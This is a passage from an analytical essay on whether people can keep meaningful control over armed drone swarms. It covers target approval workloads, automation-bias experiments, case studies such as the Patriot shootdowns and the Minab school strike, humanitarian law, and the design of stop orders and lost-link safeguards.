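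Trust can also limit how many drones a crew flies. Because one person can't rescue a whole swarm, as Kupriienko says, designers have to decide beforehand what each drone should do if a bomb fails to release or the drone loses its bearings. The right response depends partly on whether the drone is over Ukrainian or Russian positions. A crew that doubts the designers' choices has good reason to fly only as many drones as it could rescue by hand. Attention then indirectly limits the size of the swarm, even though giving an order to 20 drones takes no longer than giving it to three.

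Human span of control directly limits the number of drones that can be used wherever a person flies the last stretch. Suppose five cargo drones reach their destination together, each can wait nine minutes, and the operator needs three minutes to guide each one in. The operator can start on a new drone at minutes 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the fifth has to turn back. The fan-out formula gives the same answer, 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. A second operator would double the number.

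Nobody has published a comparison in which the same unit changed one of these factors at a time, so their order of importance is uncertain. The evidence suggests that radio links, launch crews and trust matter more than attention for groups that attack by themselves, and that attention matters more for groups that a pilot has to guide in one by one. MarketBeat (2026) reported that Fink, whose company sells a way to coordinate drones, told investors in May 2026 that drone warfare was no longer limited by hardware but by the ability to coordinate, control and scale the systems. But one of the three core challenges he named was keeping drones working when communications fail, which would remain even if operators had unlimited attention.

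### The developers' reply

Developers regard most of these limits as temporary. Kupriienko says swarms are rare because they are harder to engineer than single drones and because units need extra equipment, new training and different spare parts to use them. His company spent the six or seven months before May 2026 adapting its software to small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPVs. In April it agreed to use jam-resistant radios from HIMERA, another Ukrainian company, in its next system. Lebedenko thinks mass deployment is possible "in the coming years."

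Some of this is plausible. Manufacturers can improve radios, and trust can grow as testers trace each error to its cause and correct it, which Kupriienko says is his company's aim. But his description of jamming as a race between shield and sword implies that the enemy's jamming will improve too. Earlier forecasts have also been too optimistic. In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, announced that the first Ukrainian swarm should be in service by the end of that year, but Tsvok was still talking about tests the following May. Kryzhanivska pointed out in 2025 that developers still had to get drones of different types to recognise one another and work within a single system, and were advised to start with drones of the same type.

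## Whether an order to a swarm settles what is attacked

Accounts of Ukrainian swarm missions disagree about whether the operator sees a target before ordering the attack. How much that matters depends on the order. An operator who sends drones against a particular radar has chosen the target, even without ever seeing it on screen, but one who tells them to attack whatever they find has not. Choice is the first condition of tool-like authority, and one way to test for it is to ask what the operator could have named before launch.

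### Four orders, from a list to a goal

| Order | What software still decides | What a person could name beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Strike these three listed objects | Which drones go, by which routes, and whether each object is still there | Each object |
| Strike any rocket launcher in this valley until 14:00 | Also which objects are launchers, and which of them to attack | The type, the place and the deadline, but no individual vehicle |
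| Strike anything hostile in this valley | Also what counts as hostile | Only the place |
| Stop the enemy advance | Also where to act, and whether to destroy vehicles, a bridge, fuel or something else | Only the intended result |

With a list of targets, the drones' software has to determine little more than a cruise missile's does. A list works best for targets that can't move. If one of the three objects is a vehicle that drove off an hour ago, the drones have to search for it, and the order becomes more like the one about launchers.

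A commander who orders a swarm to attack launchers chooses a class of objects, but programmers have defined that class. They decided, for example, whether it includes a burnt-out launcher or a truck that carries spare rockets. The commander can ask about the definition before launch, and testers can measure how often the software misclassifies objects.

Commanders give up the most choice when they order a swarm to attack "hostile" targets. A launcher has a shape that a camera can recognise, but hostility depends on who people are and what they are doing. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a shepherd, and a soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Software has to rely on substitutes such as a weapon, a uniform or movement towards friendly positions, so whoever picked those substitutes made much of the choice about what is attacked.

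An order to stop an advancing column leaves the choice of method to the swarm's software. The software could carry out the order by destroying the ten leading vehicles or by destroying the bridge in front of them, which may be a town's only route to a hospital. A commander who would accept only one of these plans has to say so beforehand or see the software's plan before the drones carry it out.

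Only the list fully meets the condition of choice, and the order about launchers partly meets it. But a person can narrow a broad order later. If software responds to "stop the enemy advance" by proposing twelve vehicles, and an officer examines and approves each one, the officer has turned the broad order into a list of targets.

The officer still chooses from what the software presents. War on the Rocks (2026) describes one version of this problem as the "triage trap", in which software filters out the alternatives and shows a commander a single best target, so the commander never knows what the alternatives were. An officer who approves the bridge as the target may never learn that the vehicles were an option.

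### How many people approval takes

Suppose a swarm proposes 40 targets in ten minutes. One person reviewing them all has 15 seconds for each (600 ÷ 40). If each review should take a minute, finishing all 40 in ten minutes takes four people. As with the armoured column, the number of reviewers needed depends on how fast targets arrive and how long each check takes, not on the number of drones.

| Drones | Targets proposed in ten minutes | Time per target for one person | People needed for one-minute reviews |
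|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 200 seconds | 1 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 seconds | 4 |
| 100 | 40 | 15 seconds | 4 |
| 100 | 200 | 3 seconds | 20 |

One person can approve every target for a swarm of 100 drones sent against three objects, and spend over three minutes on each. Four reviewers for 40 targets is still far fewer people than the 25 operators needed to direct 125 drones in groups of five. An army that can't staff that hierarchy may still be able to staff target approval.

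A larger swarm tends to find more targets, and several of its drones may report the same truck. If software fails to merge the reports, 40 requests for approval may concern only 15 vehicles, and if it merges them wrongly, one approval may cover two different trucks. Approvals also go out of date, since people may have gathered around a truck seven minutes after an officer approved the attack. Checking every target a second time would double the work.

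### Experiments on people who check machines

Experiments have found both automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion, the opposite error of rejecting advice that deserves trust.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023).

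On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, include cases where the advice was correct in the total. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is doubtful because the totals appear to include trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to reject.

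If four of the 40 proposed targets were wrong and reviewers made mistakes at these rates, the chance of approving at least one wrong target would be 1 − 0.917⁴, or 29 per cent, for cadets and 55 per cent for the public. Real reviewers might do worse, because participants decided for themselves before they saw the advice, while an officer who approves targets usually sees the software's label first. An army could hide the label until the officer has answered, as the experiment did with its advice.

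*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 135 participants. They saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent, barely better than guessing.

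Holbrook and colleagues let people take as long as they liked, but extra time helped little because the evidence was gone. The cadets had only seconds but could compare the aircraft with a guide. Reviewers therefore seem to need both evidence they can check against the label and enough time to check it. The officer who mistook irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher might have benefited more from a view from another angle than from another minute with the same picture.

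Other researchers have found too little trust. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study that found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause much collateral damage. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports no automation bias in one experiment, though its author warns against generalising from it and worries more about how fast software produces targets, and how many. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, no participant mentioned blindly following the robot adviser, but people who do this may not notice.

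How much people trust a machine evidently depends on the task, their training and what they have heard about the machine. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. None of these experiments shows how carefully an officer on a night shift examines a request after already handling many others.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had about 15 seconds to intervene, the same time one reviewer has for each of 40 targets. Time was only part of the problem, because a British inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The crew was in effect carrying out an order to shoot a type of target that engineers had defined badly.

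The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed. The Register (2004) reported that the British defence ministry blamed a "system error" and inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. Two days after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. But an official review board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", so the same automation had also protected people.

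According to Armed Forces Journal, US Army researchers recommended giving operators more effective control and reassessing how much expertise crews need. But overruling the machine is not always safer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

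### Fast review in Gaza and Iran

The best-known reports of hurried approval concern databases rather than swarms, but the reviewer's job is similar. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army was using a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), the list reportedly held up to 37,000 people at one point, and sources said officers knew it was only 90 per cent accurate. One source quoted by Longreads (2024) spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was male, which would miss civilian men marked by mistake.

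The army denies this account. According to the IDF (2024), Lavender is a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. It says an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Fortune could not verify the unnamed officers' claims, and Kahn and colleagues consider the reports that reviews took seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the system's effects to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. The army's account covers its rules rather than what the officers say happened in practice, so records of how long reviews took would be more useful than either account.

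The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Reviewing 37,000 targets at ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or a month for 20 people working ten hours a day. An army could review them all if it accepted the delay or assigned more people.

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. It used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff prepare attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, *AI at war in Iran*, 2026). On that first day, 28 February, two American missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill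 chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school was a listed target. It stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the database still classed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite pictures had for years shown a wall, a football pitch and play markings. Someone had named the place beforehand, as the most precise of the four orders requires, but had mistaken it for a military site.

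Accounts differ on the software's role in the school strike in Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. CNN's sources said the targeting platform did contain alerts, but that commanders in a hurry ignored them (Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

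Both accounts mention haste and missing staff. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would have taken 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people.

Software can also give reviewers more time. Drew Cukor, who founded the Pentagon program behind Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. An army could use the hours saved to examine each target more closely. In Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike about ten times as many targets as it could have before.

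### What the law asks of whoever decides

Three rules in Additional Protocol I govern the choice of target. **Distinction** requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Required **precautions** include verifying targets and cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but accept the basic rules as customary law.

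A United Nations mission concluded that the United States broke this duty in the Minab strike, because it did not take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. The mission considered this worse than negligence. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

Proportionality is harder to judge in advance when the order is broad. A commander with a list of three objects can weigh the value of each against the likely harm to civilians nearby. If the order covers any launcher in the valley, the commander can make that judgment only for a typical launcher, and a particular one may be parked beside a clinic. A fixed rule, such as no strikes within 200 metres of a clinic, would help where the map shows clinics correctly.

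Lawyers disagree about how often someone has to make these judgements. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. If an hour of strikes by a swarm is one attack, the commander might assess it once, before launch. If each strike on a separate target is an attack, someone has to assess each one. Article 36, a British disarmament group, has argued that a weapon should not proceed from one attack to another without a person's legal judgement.

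Suppose a swarm can destroy 20 supply trucks. Nineteen are in open country. Hitting the last, which is beside a clinic, would probably kill eight civilians. Eight deaths might not be excessive if the attack as a whole stops an enemy division's supplies, but they would almost certainly be excessive for destroying one truck.

Judging each strike separately can also be misleading. If four radars cover the same gap in an air defence, destroying one achieves nothing unless the other three are destroyed too. When Britain, Germany and several other countries joined the protocol, they declared that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, and not only of isolated parts of it.

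Even on their reading, the law limits what a swarm's commander may order. If the drones can stop the supplies without hitting the truck beside the clinic, the duty to take precautions probably requires sparing that truck. The protocol also forbids bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town as though they were one. Some armies' own rules are stricter. The IDF says its officers must assess each strike individually and may not approve strikes by category. That would seem to rule out ordering a swarm to hit any launcher it finds, unless someone assesses each strike.

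### When software translates the order

All this assumes that the software has interpreted the order correctly. In a system like the Pentagon's orchestrator, a commander might say, "Hit the launchers north of the road, but stay away from the farm." The software would have to work out which road the commander meant, how far north to search, what counts as a launcher, whether the farm includes its fields, how far away to stay and when to stop. If it gets each of these six right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will misinterpret about one order in 17.

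SMART-LLM (2023), by Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, is one of several systems that use language models to command groups of robots. The model divides an instruction into subtasks, forms teams of robots with the right skills and assigns the work. If it divides the instruction wrongly, the error can affect every later step, and the robots may coordinate perfectly on a task nobody requested.

AutoTAMP (2023), by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, uses a language model to translate instructions into temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements such as "visit A before B and never enter C". An ordinary planning program then works out the movements. A program can detect a translation that breaks the rules of the notation, but a valid translation with the wrong meaning, such as B before A, can be caught only by checking it against the original instruction. AutoTAMP uses the language model for this check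 too, but the model may misread the instruction the same way twice, just as two drones running the same program may both mistake pipes for rockets.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so early error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But even a better model doesn't have the information a commander forgot to include in an order. The system can prompt the commander for it, which takes time, or fill the gap with an assumption.

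Defenders of spoken orders reply that read-back, simulation and fixed limits will catch most mistakes. Swarm-GPT (2023), by Jiao and colleagues, uses two of these safeguards in drone shows. A language model proposes drone positions to match the music, and a conventional planner changes the paths where necessary to prevent collisions. The user can watch the result in simulation and ask for changes before any drone takes off.

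Simulation is less reliable for a battlefield than for a drone show, because a simulated battlefield contains only the launchers, farms and people that somebody has put on the map. Fixed limits on area or number of strikes cap the harm even when the software has misunderstood the order, though they don't prevent the first mistake.

Read-back helps most if the software shows its interpretation on a map. If it only repeats "avoiding the farm", the commander can't tell that it doesn't count the fields as part of the farm. When the order lists three objects, the map can show everything the swarm will attack. If the order is to attack launchers in a valley, the map can show the boundary and the deadline but not the targets, which the commander can check only after the drones find them. A read-back at that stage amounts to target approval.

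## Whether a supervisor can foresee and stop what a swarm does

After an officer approves a launcher as a target, the drones may fly for several minutes before they strike. In that time the launcher may drive off, people may gather around it, or the swarm may split up. The officer's authority over the attack then depends on being able to foresee what the swarm will do and to stop it, which are the second and third conditions of tool-like authority.

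### Group behaviour that no rule states

Many swarm programs give every vehicle the same few rules: keep a distance from neighbours, match their direction and stay near them. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) simulated 40 robots with rules of this kind. Every two seconds, each robot set its direction to the average of its own and its neighbours'. When the operator switched on the spacing rules, each robot also moved away from neighbours closer than 1.5 metres and towards those farther than 3 metres. Each robot could sense neighbours only within 4 metres.

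Robots that follow these rules move as a flock, although the rules cover neither flocking nor splitting up. If the flock meets a tower, some robots may pass it on the left and others on the right. Once the gap between the two groups exceeds 4 metres, they can't sense each other. The operator then has two flocks, and one may be heading for a village even though both are obeying every rule.

Engineers call a swarm's group behaviour emergent. According to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), developers program individual robots but want a certain behaviour from the whole group, and they often find the right rules by trial and error. Because they control the group only indirectly, its failures are also hard to diagnose. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) warns that researchers whose swarm fails may assume it needs more robots, when it may already have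 too many.

### Too many cases to test

A robot on an 8-by-8 grid, facing one of four directions, can be in 256 states. Three such robots have 256³ combinations, or about 17 million, which a computer can check. Ten robots have about 10²⁴ combinations, and fifty have about 10¹²⁰. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reports that earlier researchers could not check more than three robots on a grid of this size and had to extrapolate to larger swarms. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) gives a similar limit of fewer than four robots for models that closely match the robots' real software.

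Losses and radio failures add more cases. In a swarm of 50 drones, any combination may be missing, which gives 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁵. If each drone sends an update to every other, one round takes 2,450 messages. Any of them may fail to arrive, so there are about 10⁷³⁷ possible patterns of lost messages per round.

One test of a car can stand for many because similar conditions usually produce similar results. A swarm is harder to test because one robot passing a tower on the left instead of the right may change what the whole group does. Developers can still estimate how often a swarm splits by running a sample of cases, provided that the sample resembles the battlefield.

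Few researchers have tested swarms in realistic conditions. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 papers presenting new swarm methods. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent, or about three papers, reported flights with more than three drones.

### Auctions leave a record

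Swarms that divide their work through a central planner or an auction are easier to audit. Suppose two drones could search the same street. Drone 12 bids 40 seconds of flying time and drone 31 bids 55, so drone 12 gets the job. An investigator can later read the bids and check that the lower one won. A supervisor can also see the assignment before the drone arrives.

When a flock turns left, there is no decision to turn that an investigator can look up. Explaining the turn would require the position and direction of every robot at every step, and the robots themselves may not have that information. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems' Worldviews* (2020) presents a debugging display for about ten agents and notes that members of large swarms rarely have a picture of the whole swarm. Each typically reacts to its own state and its immediate neighbours.

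Auctions and central planners have weaknesses too. If drone 31 never receives drone 12's bid, both may fly to the same street or attack the same truck. The supervisor could learn the cause from the log afterwards, but might not have foreseen the mistake. Phillips and colleagues found a centralised approach to collision checking too unreliable with the small radios their drones could carry.

### Recognising a swarm's behaviour and predicting its next state

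Supervisors might not need to understand the rules if they could tell what a swarm was doing by watching it. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed 72 people videos of 2,048 simulated robots gathering, flocking or spreading out. At first, half the robots moved at random. Each correct answer halved the share that did not, so the random share rose to 75 per cent and then to 87.5 per cent.

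On average, people could still name the behaviour when 85 per cent of the robots were moving at random. Gathering was the easiest to recognise, and longer viewing helped most with flocking, because the robots take time to start moving in the same direction. People did worst when every robot moved at random, which suggests that they saw patterns where there were none. They chose from a short list of behaviours, but a supervisor may have to notice one that nobody has listed.

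Prediction was harder. In another of Walker's experiments, 26 people watched 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds and drew the area they expected the swarm to occupy at the end. The score was the overlap between the drawn and actual areas, divided by the total area the two covered together.

| Behaviour | All predictions | Predictions in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | 65.8% | 63.1% |
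| Gathering | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

Early predictions are the most useful because they leave time to intervene. For flocking, a score of 25.4 per cent means that a drawing of exactly the right size would cover only about 40 per cent of the ground where the swarm ended up. The participants gave no orders, and an operator who had chosen the swarm's destination would probably do better. But an operator worried about a clinic needs to know whether *any* drone will reach it, which is harder than guessing where most of them will go.

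People predicted equally well whether they saw every robot or only the swarm's centre and two ellipses showing its spread, although most preferred to see every robot. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), online players who steered swarms finished fastest when they saw only the average position and the spread. They were slowest with an outline around the outermost robots, which a single straggler could stretch.

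Someone steering a swarm can usually ignore a single drone that strays from the group. In an armed swarm, that drone may be about to hit the wrong house, and a display that shows only the swarm's averages would hide it.

### When a correction makes things worse

The fan-out formula assumes that a vehicle does worse the longer its operator ignores it. A swarm may do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while, an effect that Walker, Nunnally and colleagues call neglect benevolence. The swarm needs time to settle after an order, and a correction sent too early can disrupt that process.

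In their simulation, 21 people guided the 40 robots towards hidden targets. Each robot misread an ordered direction by a random angle, then reduced the error by averaging with its neighbours. If the errors are independent and the averaging reaches all 40 robots, the error in their common direction is about a sixth (1/√40) of a typical robot's initial error. The averaging can take several rounds, and each new order gives every robot a new error, so an operator who keeps correcting the swarm leaves the robots too little time to reduce their errors.

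When signals took 10 seconds to travel each way, operators waited longer between orders. They gave about 18 direction orders on average instead of 28, and the swarm stayed better connected. But the operators also found fewer targets, 16.7 instead of 19.9, probably because they were working from old pictures. The experiment is good evidence that waiting keeps a swarm connected, but weaker evidence that it helps the mission.

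Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of mathematically simple (linear) systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment to send an order. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to approximate that moment. Displays that show how far the robots agree can help. Software has been less successful at limiting the damage from bad orders. Ashcraft (2019), in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, reports that a program designed to do this seemed to work with simulated operators but failed with real ones.

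A supervisor who sees a swarm drifting towards a clinic has to judge whether it is still turning. Correcting its course mid-turn may split the swarm, but waiting may kill people if the swarm has already settled on that course. Engineers can make this choice easier by separating orders about weapons from orders about movement. A drone can withhold fire without first coordinating with its neighbours, so the supervisor can stop the attack immediately and correct the course later.

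### How a stop order travels

In the simulation, a stop order switched off the robots' motors. That works for robots on wheels, but a fixed-wing drone would crash, so designers have to decide what an aircraft should do instead. It might withhold its weapon and circle, for example. The order then has to get through several steps:

1. The supervisor notices a problem, in a picture that is already slightly out of date.
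2. The supervisor decides to stop the attack and gives the order.
3. The control station sends the order to the drones, directly or through other drones.
4. Each drone checks that the order is genuine.
5. If the drone has not yet released its weapon, its software cancels the attack.
6. The drone confirms that it has stopped.

If the supervisor's picture is 2 seconds old, the supervisor takes 5 seconds to react and the order takes 1 second to arrive, the total delay is 8 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time, so the order comes too late if the target was closer than that when the picture was taken. Reactions may also be slower after a long quiet period. Hussein and Abbass report that people with too little to do become more like observers than supervisors, and much less able to correct a failure.

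Relaying the order through other drones extends its range but adds points of failure. If the order has to cross five links that each work 95 per cent of the time, it gets through 77 per cent of the time. Sending it three times raises this to about 99 per cent if the attempts fail independently, but a jammer may block all three.

Phillips and colleagues gave each drone a second radio, used only for control from the ground. This keeps traffic among the drones from delaying a stop order, but an enemy can attack the second channel too. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of the command link as a "major" hazard and control of the swarm by an outsider as "catastrophic". Designers therefore can't drop authentication to make a stop order easier to send.

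The supervisor may not know whether an order to stop worked. A drone that doesn't reply may have stopped but be unable to report it, or it may never have received the order.

### What drones do when they lose contact

If a drone never receives the stop order, the result depends on its lost-link behaviour. Designers have four main options.

| Lost-link behaviour | Effect on an attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
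| Return to base | Ends it, if the drone can find its way | A jammer can send the swarm home, and the enemy may follow it to the launch crew |
| Hold position | Suspends it until contact returns | The drone uses up its battery and is easy to shoot down |
| Land | Ends it | An armed drone may fall into enemy hands or injure whoever finds it |
| Continue the mission | Lets it go ahead | Nobody can stop the drone while it is out of contact |

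Giacomossi and colleagues propose a safety monitor for search-and-rescue swarms that runs on separate hardware from the software coordinating the drones. It forces a drone to return to base if a regular signal called a heartbeat stops for too long or the radio signal becomes too weak, and to land if satellite navigation becomes unreliable. The design is still a concept that nobody has flown.

An army that adapted this design would have to solve two problems. First, a jammer might block the radio and satellite navigation together, in which case one rule would require the drone to return and the other would require it to land. Second, the heartbeat comes from the swarm's own network, so if 50 drones stayed in touch with one another but lost their commander, the monitors might detect nothing wrong. In an armed swarm, the heartbeat would have to come from the commander's station.

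### Five drones out of fifty

Suppose a commander orders 50 armed drones to stop an attack while 10 per cent of them are out of contact. Forty-five break off and five carry on. If each drone carries one weapon, there may still be five strikes.

A link that is reliable enough to stop a small group of drones may not be reliable enough to stop a large one. If each drone has an independent 90 per cent chance of receiving an order to stop, there is a 73 per cent chance that all three drones in a group will receive it. For 50 drones, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 50, the commander needs a 99.8 per cent chance of reaching each one.

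Software that helps a swarm recover from losses could make the problem worse. In the framework proposed by Giacomossi and colleagues, healthy drones take over the tasks of a faulty neighbour. If an armed swarm used similar software, the five drones might register the other 45 as lost and take over their most important targets. Designers could reduce this risk by programming each drone that receives the stop order to relay it to its neighbours and mark its own task as cancelled. Neither measure would help if the five were cut off from all the others.

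Even a good lost-link rule takes time to work. If the five drones turn back only after 30 seconds without a signal, each can fly another 450 metres and may attack in that time.

### Safeguards and their costs

**Limits on area and time** still work when the radio fails, because the drone can check them itself. They would keep the five drones in the example inside the area the commander chose and end their attack at the deadline, but they would not prevent a strike inside the area before then. A tight boundary also makes a drone turn back from a launcher just outside it. The time limit is harder for an enemy to defeat, because an onboard clock can run without an outside signal while a boundary depends on navigation.

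**Permission that expires** lets a drone use its weapon only if it has recently received a renewal from the commander's station. Suppose the station sends a renewal every second and jamming blocks 90 per cent of them, the loss rate Kupriienko says his system can tolerate. If the losses are independent, the effect of the jamming depends on how long each permission lasts.

| Permission lasts | Distance a drone can fly before it expires | Drones without permission at any moment, out of 50 |
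|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 150 metres | About 17 |
| 30 seconds | 450 metres | About 2 |
| 60 seconds | 900 metres | Fewer than 1 |

A short permission quickly disarms a drone that is out of contact, but it also disarms a third of the drones in a swarm that nobody wants to stop. With a 60-second permission, almost every drone stays armed, but one that misses a stop order can fly nearly a kilometre before its weapon locks. If jamming blocks every message, the whole swarm loses permission in all three cases.

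**A weapon lock that opens only on a signal** is stricter. If each signal releases one weapon against one target, the lock enforces target approval even when the coordination software fails. The five drones could not attack unless they had already received a release signal. However, an enemy can protect its launchers by blocking the signal, and the swarm needs enough people to approve its targets.

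**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a system has a property. Phillips and colleagues had each drone calculate a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones acted to avoid a collision. The check took about half a second, and the team reported no collisions in six outdoor flights with eight drones.

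Broadcasting took most of that half-second. If the broadcasting time grew in proportion to the number of drones, a swarm of 50 would need two to three seconds, leaving little of the four-second warning. The boxes are also deliberately larger than necessary, which can cause false alarms. In one example, two drones appeared to be on a collision course when the computer had one millisecond for the calculation, but not when it had 50 milliseconds.

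Some proofs avoid the problem of size. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) shows that a swarm can form a chosen pattern, and its proof works for any number of robots because it checks the situations one robot can encounter locally instead of every arrangement of the group. Proving that drones will never attack a civilian truck would be much harder, because someone would have to define a civilian truck mathematically. Learned software adds another difficulty, since a neural network may respect a limit in training and violate it in a new situation (*Computing on the Fly*, 2026). In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues therefore combine formal proofs with simulations and trials on real robots.

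**Displays that show intent** help the supervisor notice a problem in time to stop the drones. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested a display that projected each robot's course up to 20 seconds ahead. Under the same signal delay, people found 16.7 targets without the display and 18.9 with it, close to the 19.9 they found with no delay. But the display projected each course as if the robot would keep its present speed and direction, so it would not have shown in advance that a flock would split at a tower.

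If software assigns tasks to particular drones, the display can show those assignments. It can also warn of trouble, as in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, where a program checks during the mission whether the robots are meeting timing requirements. Supervisors must also be able to act on what they see. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists the ability to override the system among the conditions for meaningful control, along with what operators can see and how the system shows uncertainty.

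### Jamming and the stop order

A drone that has lost contact can't determine whether its commander wants it to continue or has sent a stop order that never arrived. Designers have to choose beforehand which of these to assume. If the drone stops, jamming can defeat it, but if it continues, the commander can't call it back.

Developers who want drones to keep operating after losing their signal argue that the enemy could otherwise stop them by jamming. Ukrainian planners have prepared for a front with no radio connection, and Chinese engineers advertise a swarm that can finish its mission without a signal. Supporters can also point out that nobody can call back an artillery shell after firing it, and that a commander can limit a swarm's area, time and targets before launch.

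Critics answer that a swarm, unlike a shell, may search for an hour as people move around below. If someone must be able to switch the weapon off in time, as the ICRC recommends, an army should not use it where jamming prevents this, even if the army loses a military advantage.

The comparison with a shell is fair for a drone two minutes from a radar its commander has named, but much weaker for one still looking for a target. An army could let the first drone finish its attack and lock the second one's weapon as soon as contact fails. The army would then lose most of its ability to hunt mobile launchers under jamming, which is one of the main reasons to want an autonomous swarm. A commander who keeps that ability has to accept that nobody can stop the search while the jamming lasts.
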